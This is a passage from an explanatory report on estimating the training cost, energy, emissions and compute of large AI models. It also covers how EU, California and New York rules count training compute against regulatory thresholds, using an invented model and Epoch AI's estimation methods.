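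Measurements of inference give a partial check on the overheads. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the whole server used 1.7 to 1.8 times as much energy as its GPUs, close to Epoch AI's value. Google's figures for Gemini prompts imply a ratio of only about 1.4 for its own machines and a facility overhead of 1.09. With a server overhead of 1.4, the Llama estimate falls to about 25 GWh. Multiplying the server's 10.2 kilowatts by 1.82 is a common mistake that counts the server overhead twice.

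Electricity is a small part of the cost. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 32 GWh costs about $2.5 million, or 4% of the $62 million for renting the chips.

### Carbon

Emissions are the energy used multiplied by the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the carbon dioxide released per unit generated. Wang and colleagues use the average intensity for the region where the developer trained the model, or a world average of 0.445 tonnes per megawatt-hour if they can't identify the region.

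Their estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is 8,176 tonnes, close to the disclosed 8,930. Dividing each by the 21.6 GWh used by the chips alone gives 0.38 and 0.41 tonnes per megawatt-hour, near the American average. Both figures therefore seem to assume that the chips ran at rated power with little or no server overhead, so the fact that they are close doesn't show that either is right. At 32 GWh and 0.38 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the run emitted about 12,000 tonnes, a third more than the disclosed figure.

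When chip-hours are unknown, Wang and colleagues start from the operation count and use a formula in which utilization cancels out. This is equivalent to assuming that a chip running at 35% of its peak speed draws 35% of its rated power. If it draws 75%, the result is too low by about half, although a separate allowance for delays makes up some of the gap. Among 292 models with disclosed emissions, about 74% of their estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed figures, after they dropped the largest and smallest 5% of errors.

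They also report an average of 0.14 tonnes per 10¹⁸ FLOP for foundation and other standalone models. At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B would have emitted 5.3 million tonnes, about 600 times the disclosed amount, so the unit should almost certainly be kilograms.

A developer can report two different carbon emissions totals for the same electricity. A location-based figure uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. A market-based figure uses the carbon intensity of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, including through certificates from wind and solar farms. Meta's model card gives 8,930 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for Llama 3.1 405B by the first method and zero by the second, because Meta matches its electricity use with purchases of renewable energy. The location-based figure is better for comparing training runs, since signing a contract doesn't change which power stations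 supply the data centre at a given moment.

The grid can matter just as much. BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where most electricity is nuclear, and disclosed emissions of 24.7 tonnes. If its A100 chips drew their rated 400 watts, that is about 0.05 tonnes per megawatt-hour, an eighth of the American average. None of these figures includes the emissions from making the chips.

### Which assumptions matter most

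For Llama 3.1 405B, changing one assumption at a time from a starting point of $62 million, 32 GWh and 12,000 tonnes gives:

| Assumption changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Rental price of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour | $46–77 million |
| Amortised method, at half the cloud cost | $31 million |
| All development compute, at 1.2 to 10 times the final run | $74–620 million |
| Servers at full rated power | 42 GWh |
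| No server overhead | 17.5 GWh |
| Facility overhead of 1.25, for less efficient data centres | 37 GWh |
| Carbon intensity from BLOOM's to the world average | 1,700–14,000 tonnes |
| Market-based accounting | 0 tonnes |

The cost estimate depends most on what it covers, while the carbon estimate depends most on location and accounting method. If Meta had published only the operation count, the estimates would also depend on a guess at utilization. A range of 20 to 50% gives 21 to 53 million chip-hours, and every cost and energy figure in the table would change in proportion.

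## Calculating training compute under the law

Some lawmakers have set thresholds for AI models in dollars, but the main laws now set them in computing operations. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the one in California and New York is 10²⁶. The European Commission has published a fairly detailed list of what to count. The American definitions are only a sentence or two long, so developers there have to decide much more for themselves.

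An invented model shows how much the choice of rule matters. Its developer used these amounts of compute, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

- Pre-training: 6.5
- Generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private, including discarded samples: 1
- Reinforcement learning, including the answers the model wrote: 3
- Training the teacher model that wrote the synthetic data: 20
- Training a reward model: 0.5
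- Training a branch that the developer later discarded: 1
- Recomputation to save memory: 1.5

The count under the European rules is 10.5, just above the threshold of 10. Leaving out the synthetic data lowers it to 9.5, just below the threshold, and counting everything raises it to 33.5.

### The European texts

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk" if the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its provider must then notify the Commission and manage those risks. Under Recital 111, the cumulative amount includes the computation behind any work meant to make the model more capable before deployment. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

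An annex to the European Commission's guidelines sets out how to count training compute under the EU AI Act. The Commission approved the text on 18 July 2025 and formally adopted the guidelines that November, with different paragraph numbers. The guidelines don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

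The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 changes, including new enforcement powers for the Commission's AI Office. None of them alters the compute threshold or what counts towards it.

The Commission can still adjust the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

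### Two meanings of "training compute"

In the European Commission's annex, the term has two meanings:

- For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.
- For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it means the cumulative compute.

A developer uses the narrow figure to check whether its model counts as general-purpose, for which the Commission's indicative threshold is 10²³ FLOP, and the cumulative figure to check the 10²⁵ FLOP notification threshold. For the invented model, the narrow figure is 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the cumulative figure is 10.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The narrow figure is lower because it excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which doesn't update any parameters. A developer that used the narrow figure for both checks would wrongly conclude that it didn't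 have to notify the Commission.

The answers a model generates during reinforcement learning are a less clear case. Erben and colleagues treat them as contributing directly to updates, but the annex doesn't mention them. Generating them takes a fifth to a quarter of the operations in a typical run, so leaving them out would cut the 3 units of reinforcement learning to about 2.3. This uncertainty affects only the narrow figure. The cumulative figure should include this compute, because the Commission's general rule for it is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

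### The cumulative count, step by step

1. Add up the pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: 6.5 + 3 = 9.5.
2. Add the forward passes that generated any synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including rejected samples: 9.5 + 1 = 10.5.
3. Add the compute that trained any weights the developer merged into the model or started from. The invented model has none.
4. Leave out everything on the Commission's list of exclusions.

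For the second step, the European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10.

Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, whoever generated the data, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The annex does not state how long the data must have been public. The developer of the invented model could therefore lower its count from 10.5 to 9.5 by publishing its dataset before training, without changing the training itself. Publishing would also give competitors the data, which may deter some developers.

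A developer that starts from an existing model, including a free open one, has to count the compute used to train it. For merged models, the Commission's wording suggests adding together the training compute of the original models, even where Erben and colleagues would count only the largest amount.

The Commission lists the following as compute that developers may leave out:

- generating public synthetic data
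- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) that don't improve the model
- work that helps only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research and failed synthetic data experiments
- training the parent model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models
- recomputation

Several of these exclusions are narrow. The one for reward models covers training them but not running them. For a reinforcement learning run that uses a reward model and a critic that are each as large as the main model, the full count is 18 operations per parameter per token. The developer can leave out the 6 used to train the critic but must include the 2 the reward model uses to read the answers, so the legal count is about 12. A strict regulator might also want to count the critic's forward pass, since the main model's updates use its predictions.

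The exclusion for parent models covers the compute used to train them, but not the forward passes in which a teacher model computes output probabilities for the student's text. The annex doesn't mention these passes, but they contribute to the student's capabilities, so they should count under the general rule.

The discarded branch is the most doubtful item in the invented model. If its only value was what the researchers learned from it, it falls under the exclusion for human learning, and the count stays at 10.5. But training three versions and releasing the best one is similar to generating 100 samples and keeping 10, where the compute for the rejected samples is included. If the branch is treated the same way, the total would be 11.5. The annex gives no example of a discarded training branch.

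Developers can easily include recomputation by accident. For example, if the developer of the invented model used hardware utilization instead of model FLOP utilization, its estimate would be 12.0, not 10.5.

### The teacher

The largest exclusion in the example is the teacher's 20 units. Casper and colleagues cite an earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines in support of counting teacher models. The text of 18 July excludes the training of teacher models, so the Commission seems to have changed its position.

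The developer may still have the same duties for the teacher. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the teacher is above the threshold, so the developer would have to notify the European Commission if it placed the teacher on the EU market. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if it is used internally for processes essential to providing a product or service to others. A teacher used only to generate training data would probably fall outside this description, though the Commission doesn't discuss this case.

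The Commission also defines a "model" broadly. Any development by the same provider after the large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, and the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from the next. If a company distils its own 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, regulators could treat the student as a version of the teacher. The student would then share the teacher's classification, and its own compute count would matter much less.

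### Margin, rounding and timing

Developers must count every operation equally, whatever its precision, and document their assumptions. They may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If they report 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be between about 7.4 × 10^24 and 13.7 × 10^24. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 14.3 × 10^24, the true figure could be above or below the threshold of 10^25. The annex has no rule for these cases, and the duty to notify depends on the estimate. Two careful teams could estimate 9.5 × 10^24 and 10.5 × 10^24 for the same model, both within the margin, and only the second would have to notify.

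The European Commission asks for the figure to two significant digits. The invented model's 1.05 × 10²⁵ becomes 1.1 × 10²⁵, but 1.04 × 10²⁵ would become 1.0 × 10²⁵, which appears not to exceed the threshold. Developers should keep the unrounded number and compare that with the threshold.

The Commission's own examples use a generous utilization. For an image model trained for 200,000 A100-hours, it assumes 50% of a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s:

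200,000 × 3,600 s × 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

One of the Commission's hardware examples assumes 50% utilization and comes to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10²³, exactly its threshold for general-purpose models. At 30% utilization the result would be 6.5 × 10²², below the threshold. The other hardware example, a model with 1 billion parameters trained for 370,000 H100-hours, comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, also at 50%. Published utilization for models of this size is often 14 to 20%, which would put the total nearer 2 × 10²³. A small developer that assumed 50% utilization could easily overstate its compute by more than the permitted 30%.

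Developers have to make the first estimate before pre-training begins, because they allocate chips in advance and can usually foresee the total. Once they know that the model will pass the threshold, they have two weeks to notify. Suppose the developer of the invented model had planned only 1 unit of reinforcement learning. Its first estimate would have been 8.5 units, so it would not have had to notify. If it later decided to use 3 units, the two weeks would start with that decision, not when the chips performed the 10²⁵th operation.

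It is less clear whether training after release counts. Recital 111 refers to activities before deployment, but the Commission tells developers to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which continues after release. This wording suggests that later training does count. If so, a model released at 9.0 units that receives another 1.5 units of reinforcement learning six months later would reach 10.5.

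### When another company modifies the model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version, with duties of its own, if:

compute of the modification > compute of the original ÷ 3

The test is indicative, and the European Commission expects few companies to meet it. If the modifier fine-tunes all the parameters, their number cancels out of the formula, and the modifier exceeds the limit by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. LoRA takes about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, so its limit is half as many tokens.

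Original developers often don't publish how much compute they used. A modifier that can neither find nor estimate the figure uses a fallback limit, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP (3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | Compute (FLOP) | Limit if known | Fallback limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
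| The invented model | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A model just under the threshold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |

The fallback limit is 50 times lower for Grok 4 and 90 times lower for the model just under the threshold, so a modifier has good reason to look for a usable estimate. If a tracker such as Epoch AI has published one, the modifier would also struggle to argue that no estimate was possible.

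The limit also depends on which of the two meanings of training compute applies. The student model in the earlier distillation example took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and another 2.0 × 10²⁴ to generate its data. It has no systemic risk, so the narrow figure applies and the limit is 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The cumulative figure would give a limit of about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that fine-tuned the student with 6 × 10²³ FLOP therefore becomes a provider, but would not if the cumulative figure applied.

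The one-third test also leaves a gap. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to another developer's model of 9 × 10²⁴. The total training compute is then 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the original model was below the threshold, and the addition is only 22% of its compute, so the modifier doesn't become a provider. Neither company has to notify, unless the Commission decides not to follow the indicative test or itself designates the model.

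Composer 2, by contrast, exceeds the one-third limit. By Cursor's account, about three quarters of the compute went into Cursor's own training, which is three times what the base model took and nine times the limit. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it would be the provider and would have to include the base model's compute in the cumulative count. Both rough totals for Composer 2, 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, are above the threshold.

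A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Counting integer operations closes a small gap in the EU AI Act, where Article 51(2) refers only to floating-point operations.

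The definition does not mention synthetic data, teacher models, discarded branches or recomputation, and it sets no margin of error. At 33.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the invented model stays under 10²⁶ on any count. For a model ten times as large, pre-training and reinforcement learning would come to 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and including its private synthetic data would bring the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. The more natural reading excludes that data, because generating data is not a modification applied to the model, so the larger model would not be covered. A developer that relied on this reading would be taking a legal risk, since the definition does not rule out counting the data.

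SB 53 also has no equivalent of the one-third test. If a company uses very little compute to fine-tune an open model that was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the total includes the original run and exceeds the threshold. It is less clear whether the company has "trained" a frontier model, which would make it a frontier developer. The heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so this question matters mostly for large companies that build on open models.

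The legislators seem to have known that the definition could be hard to apply. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the factors in the act that bear on its definitions include how complex it is to determine whether a model is covered and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

As first signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute to train. It also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, regardless of how much compute the distilled model itself took. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

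The cost condition made coverage depend on chip prices. At 35% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours, which cost $160 million at $2 an hour. If cheaper chips cut the cost per operation by 40%, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the law would not cover it.

The legislature then amended the act. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new version drops the cost condition and the distillation clause and follows California's definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the December text, the enlarged model's teacher, at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about $320 million, would have been a frontier model, and a student with similar capabilities would have been covered through it. Under the amended text,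 the student's coverage depends on its own compute count.

### Earlier American rules

Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on "any model that was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the EU AI Act, the order did not use the word "cumulative", and Pistillo and Villalobos point out that it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted or how to treat a model that a developer had enlarged and trained further. The threshold was a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce set detailed technical conditions. At the end of 2024, no known model had passed the threshold.

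An early draft of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. For some models, developers would have had to compare performance instead of counting operations. Casper and colleagues also list the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 AI diffusion rule, which covered exports, among the measures that relied on development cost or compute.

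### Two proposed standards

Two groups have proposed counting rules that could apply to any of these laws, and they disagree about most of the doubtful items.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting the compute that went into the final model. It excludes discarded branches, because nothing from them is in the finished weights, and recomputation, because it saves memory without making the model more capable. The Forum would let developers ignore small items that together change the total by less than 5%, such as embeddings, layer normalisation (a step that rescales values inside the model) and the gating networks in mixture-of-experts models. Developers could also start with a rough hardware estimate and do the more exact operation count only if the estimate is close to a threshold. The Forum does not mention synthetic data.

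Even a 5% allowance can decide a case. Omitting just under 5% of the invented model's 10.5 units could bring it to 9.98.

Casper and colleagues recommend counting everything that the developer spent on the way to the final system, and they present their proposal as seven principles:

1. Count all of a project's cost and compute, including teacher models, discarded branches and recomputation.
2. Exempt open resources that the developer got for free.
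3. Exempt work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemised report that outsiders can audit.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that exceeding either one is enough.
7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

Under this approach, the invented model's total is 33.5, or 13.5 if the teacher was an open model from another developer. If the developer trained the reward model only to make the system refuse criminal requests, it could subtract another 0.5, but it would have to show that this training didn't also make the system more capable. The itemised report would list each activity with its purpose, its calculation and the reasons for any exemption.

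The sixth principle addresses developers' ability to trade cost against compute. Paying people to write text is expensive but takes no compute, while generating text is cheap but takes a lot. New York's original law covered only models that exceeded both its cost and compute limits, so a developer could avoid it by staying under either one.

The Forum has the better argument on recomputation. If it were counted, two developers could train identical models and report different totals only because one had more memory. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on teacher models, because a student can gain much of its ability from a teacher whose training would otherwise go uncounted. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, and its exclusions all lower the figure. Casper and colleagues take no position on where thresholds should be. The invented model's count under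 their rules is more than three times the European count, so adopting their rules while keeping an old threshold would in effect make that threshold much stricter.

| Activity | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | European annex | California, New York | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.5 | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | Included | Included | Included | Included |
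| Private synthetic data | 1 | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included |
| Training the teacher | 20 | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included |
| Training the reward model | 0.5 | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included |
| Discarded branch | 1 | Probably excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded | Included |
| Recomputation | 1.5 | Excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded | Included |
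| Total of included items | | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 33.5 |

None of these rules counts the compute used to run the model after release. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider it, because a developer can train a smaller model and let it work longer on each problem. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than the most efficient amount can make up for about 100 times less training compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶. A developer would probably struggle to estimate inference compute before release, because it depends on how people use the model.

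## Reporting compute figures and estimating undisclosed ones

A law can require a developer to calculate its training compute and report it to a regulator. Everyone else depends mostly on what the developer chooses to publish, which is usually very little for the largest models.

### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. Nine of the questions cover compute, including the operations in the final run, the total including research, the duration, the hardware, the company that supplied it, the energy, carbon and water used, and how the developer divides compute among its teams.

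| Compute questions met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | IBM, Writer |
| 44% | DeepSeek |
| 22% | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 11% | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0% | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

The average score is 26%, or 12% without IBM and Writer. The four companies that scored 11% earned their only point by naming who supplied the computers. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the number of operations in the final training run. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that probably took the most compute, and they suggest that companies that have invested heavily in computing see it as a competitive advantage. IBM has less of an advantage to protect, since it puts the entire cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million.

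Some companies now publish less than they used to. AI21 Labs disclosed 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP and 570 to 760 megawatt-hours for its main model in 2024, but it disclosed neither in 2025. Meta published 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave it no credit for a FLOP figure for Llama 4. Companies also cooperated less with the index. According to the project's summary page, 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

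Releasing a model's weights helps outsiders because they can count the parameters themselves, but they still need the number of training tokens or the chip-hours. What they can do with a disclosure varies widely:

| Model | What the developer published | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | FLOP, tokens, parameters, GPU-hours, emissions | Count operations and compare with chip-time |
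| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | Tokens, active parameters, GPU-hours | Count operations and compare with chip-time |
| Beam (Reflection, 2026) | Chips, days, utilization, goodput | Make a hardware estimate without guessing utilization |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor, 2026) | Its own share of the total compute | Make a rough estimate from the base model |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | Cluster size, reinforcement learning relative to pre-training | Make a speculative hardware estimate |

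Even when a developer discloses detailed figures, people who copy them may misstate which models they cover. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) describes Meta as the most open developer on training emissions and gives 11,390 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for Llama 3.3. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply 0.29 kilograms per GPU-hour. At that rate, 11,390 tonnes corresponds to 39.3 million GPU-hours, the total for the three Llama 3.1 models. The figure therefore almost certainly covers all three models, not just one.

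*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss model, avoids this problem by listing what its training figure leaves out. It reports about 2 million GPU-hours for continuing to pre-train the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, or 1.1 gigawatt-hours (GWh) at an assumed 560 watts per chip. That excludes post-training, evaluation, experiments and idle time. The report also gives the project's total allocation, 9 million GPU-hours or about 5 GWh, which is 4.5 times as much. Readers can use either figure, depending on whether they want to measure the training run or the whole project.

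### What a usable statement contains

A compute figure is usable if a reader can recalculate it and tell which other figures it is comparable with. That takes six pieces of information. For Llama 3.1 405B, they would be:

- Scope: pre-training of the 405B model, leaving out fine-tuning (about 1% more), the smaller models and earlier experiments
- Method: operation count, compared with 30.84 million H100-hours
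- Number format: 16-bit without sparsity, for which an H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s
- Utilization: 35 to 37% of that peak over the whole run, not counting recomputed operations
- Range: 3.8 to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where the higher figure includes attention and the long-context stage
- Assumptions: 15.6 trillion tokens, counting repeats, and two operations per multiply-add

Scope matters most because omitting it can change a total several times over, while omitting the other items usually changes it by a factor of two or three. Utilization and number format have to appear together because the utilization percentage depends on which format's peak throughput the developer measured against.

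Stating the assumptions lets readers replace the ones they disagree with. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026), a study of very small models, does this for 2,020 H100-hours of experiments:

2,020 h × 0.6 kW × 1.30 × 1.08 ≈ 1,700 kWh

The 1.30 multiplier covers the rest of the server, and the 1.08 multiplier covers the building. Substituting Epoch AI's server multiplier of 1.82 for the 1.30 gives about 2,400 kWh. The breakdown also shows that about 5% of the total is unexplained, because the listed parts of the project add up to only 1,910 GPU-hours.

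Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 310 GWh, using a multiplier of 2.03 for equipment other than the GPUs and 1.2 for the building. The multipliers in its own database, 1.82 and 1.08, would lower the estimate to about 250 GWh. Because Epoch AI published both sets, readers can trace the difference to the multipliers.

### How Epoch AI fills the gaps

Epoch AI's database is the main public source of estimates for models whose developers publish no figure. Epoch AI prefers an operation count, then a hardware estimate, and uses benchmark scores only when it knows almost nothing else. Each step away from a reported figure adds guesswork. For a hardware estimate, the researchers may have to infer the type of chip from the company and the year, for example by assuming that Google used its newest TPUs. They also use a language model to help identify number formats, and it made errors on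 4% of a test set of 192 models.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable new base models from 2023, only 44 of which had a figure for training compute. The developers of the largest models tend to disclose the least, so the missing figures are probably not random, and a simple average of the known ones could be too low for the field as a whole.

### Estimating compute from test scores

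For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. To estimate the compute of another model, it uses each curve to find the amount that would normally produce the model's score, then combines the estimates from many benchmarks.

An invented benchmark shows how this works and where it stops working. Suppose the fitted curve is:

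score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × (log₁₀ C − 25)))

A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 50%. Solving for compute, a score of 80% implies 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 82% implies 5.7 × 10²⁵, or 16% more. But 95% implies 3.0 × 10²⁶ and 97% implies 5.5 × 10²⁶, so the same two-point increase nearly doubles the estimate. A benchmark that the best models have almost mastered therefore gives very little information about their compute.

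The method also assumes that the unknown model was trained about as efficiently as the known ones. If its developer needed only a third of the usual compute to reach a given score, the estimate will be three times too high. To limit this error for the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also checks that the estimates stay reasonable when it leaves out some scores, and combines the estimates with anything known about the developer's chips. The average error of 2.2 times in its earlier test comes from models whose compute is public, and may not apply to the most secretive developers, which could be unusually efficient.

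Epoch AI excludes these estimates from any study of how compute relates to performance, because the reasoning would be circular. The estimates come from the curve, so they lie on or near it whatever the true compute was. Suppose compute explains 60% of the variation in scores among 20 models with known compute. Adding 20 models whose compute came from the same curve halves the average unexplained variation, so compute now appears to explain 80%, even though there is no new evidence. A study of training efficiency would find that the added models were exactly as efficient as the older ones, because their estimates assumed this.

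Researchers can remove these entries by filtering the database on the column that records the estimation method. In a copy without that column, such as a spreadsheet with only names and FLOP figures, readers can't tell measured values from inferred ones.

### Confidence grades

Epoch AI's grades, Confident (within a factor of 3), Likely (10) and Speculative (31), are half a power of ten apart. Epoch AI assigns them according to what it had to assume:

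- Confident: the developer reported the figure, or everything needed to calculate it, or the only guess is a utilization between 30 and 50%.
- Likely: several details are ambiguous, such as both the number format and the type of core.
- Speculative: the main inputs, such as the size of the cluster and the length of the run, are themselves plausible ranges.

One grade covers a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, and it reflects the least certain of the three. A model with an exactly reported compute figure can therefore have a poor grade if its parameter count is a guess. The compute figure is at least as certain as the grade suggests, and may be much more certain.

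Recent utilization figures suggest that the top grade, Confident, slightly overstates the accuracy of estimates. An outsider who assumed 40% utilization for Beam but got every other input right would have overestimated its compute by a factor of 2.9, which is almost the full width of the Confident interval.

### Combining uncertain factors

A hardware estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers. Multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends gives a range that is too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once. A better way is to treat each range as a factor above and below a middle value and combine the factors through their logarithms:

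combined factor = e^√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + …)

The table takes Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4.5's cluster and run length, adds a utilization of 30 to 50%, and treats each range as a 90% interval:

| Input | Range | Middle value (square root of low × high) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000–100,000 | 63,000 | 1.58 |
| Days | 90–165 | 122 | 1.35 |
| Utilization | 30–50% | 39% | 1.29 |

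The middle estimate, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, is:

63,000 × 122 × 86,400 s × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.39 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The combined factor is e^√(0.458² + 0.303² + 0.255²) ≈ 1.83, which gives a range of 1.4 to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Multiplying the extremes would give 0.9 to 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The input with the widest range adds the most uncertainty to the estimate. Knowing the number of chips exactly would narrow the uncertainty factor from 1.83 to 1.49, while knowing the utilization exactly would narrow it only to 1.73. The best way to improve the estimate is therefore to look for evidence about the cluster first.

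The formula assumes the errors are independent. If one unreliable report supplied both the cluster size and the duration, both could be too high, and the true range would be closer to the one from multiplying the extremes. If the cluster also did other work in those months, the entire range would shift down. Because the input ranges are guesses, a factor of 1.83 doesn't make this a "Confident" estimate in Epoch AI's sense.

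The benchmark estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An error of up to a factor of 5 in either direction gives a range of 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The ranges from the two methods overlap between 1.4 × 10²⁶ and 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is probably the best public guess for the model.

### GPT-4, Grok and later evidence

Epoch AI's example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, which it put at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP using second-hand reports that gave a rough idea of the hardware and training duration. Many combinations of hardware and duration give that total. At 35% utilization, 25,000 A100s would reach it in 89 days, and 15,000 would reach it in 148. A factor of 31 either way gives a range of 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from well below the EU's threshold to above Grok 4's training compute.

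The Grok estimates rely on public statements from xAI. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok-3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled it up. It calls the underlying statements "often vague" and warns of significant uncertainty. Its cost estimate of $490 million uses a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. That range extends about 8% on either side of the middle, so nearly all the uncertainty in the cost comes from the hours.

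The hours are also hard to reconcile with the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Together they imply 57% utilization relative to the 16-bit peak, which is higher than any published figure for a run of this size. Reinforcement learning also usually runs at much lower utilization than pre-training. If half of the operations were reinforcement learning at 20% utilization and half were pre-training at 40%, the run would have taken about 530 million H100-hours. Heavy use of 8-bit arithmetic could explain part of the difference. Otherwise the FLOP figure is too high or the hours are too low.

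Later disclosures have corrected some estimates. The GPU-hours DeepSeek disclosed for R1-Zero showed that Epoch AI's figure for its reinforcement learning was probably at least six times too high. Extrapolating from earlier GPT models failed for GPT-5. Each had been about a hundred times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, so continuing the trend would have put GPT-5's pre-training at 10²⁷ FLOP. If GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI believes, the extrapolated figure was more than double the actual one, even if GPT-4.5 was at the top of the range calculated above.

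### Closed frontier models in 2026

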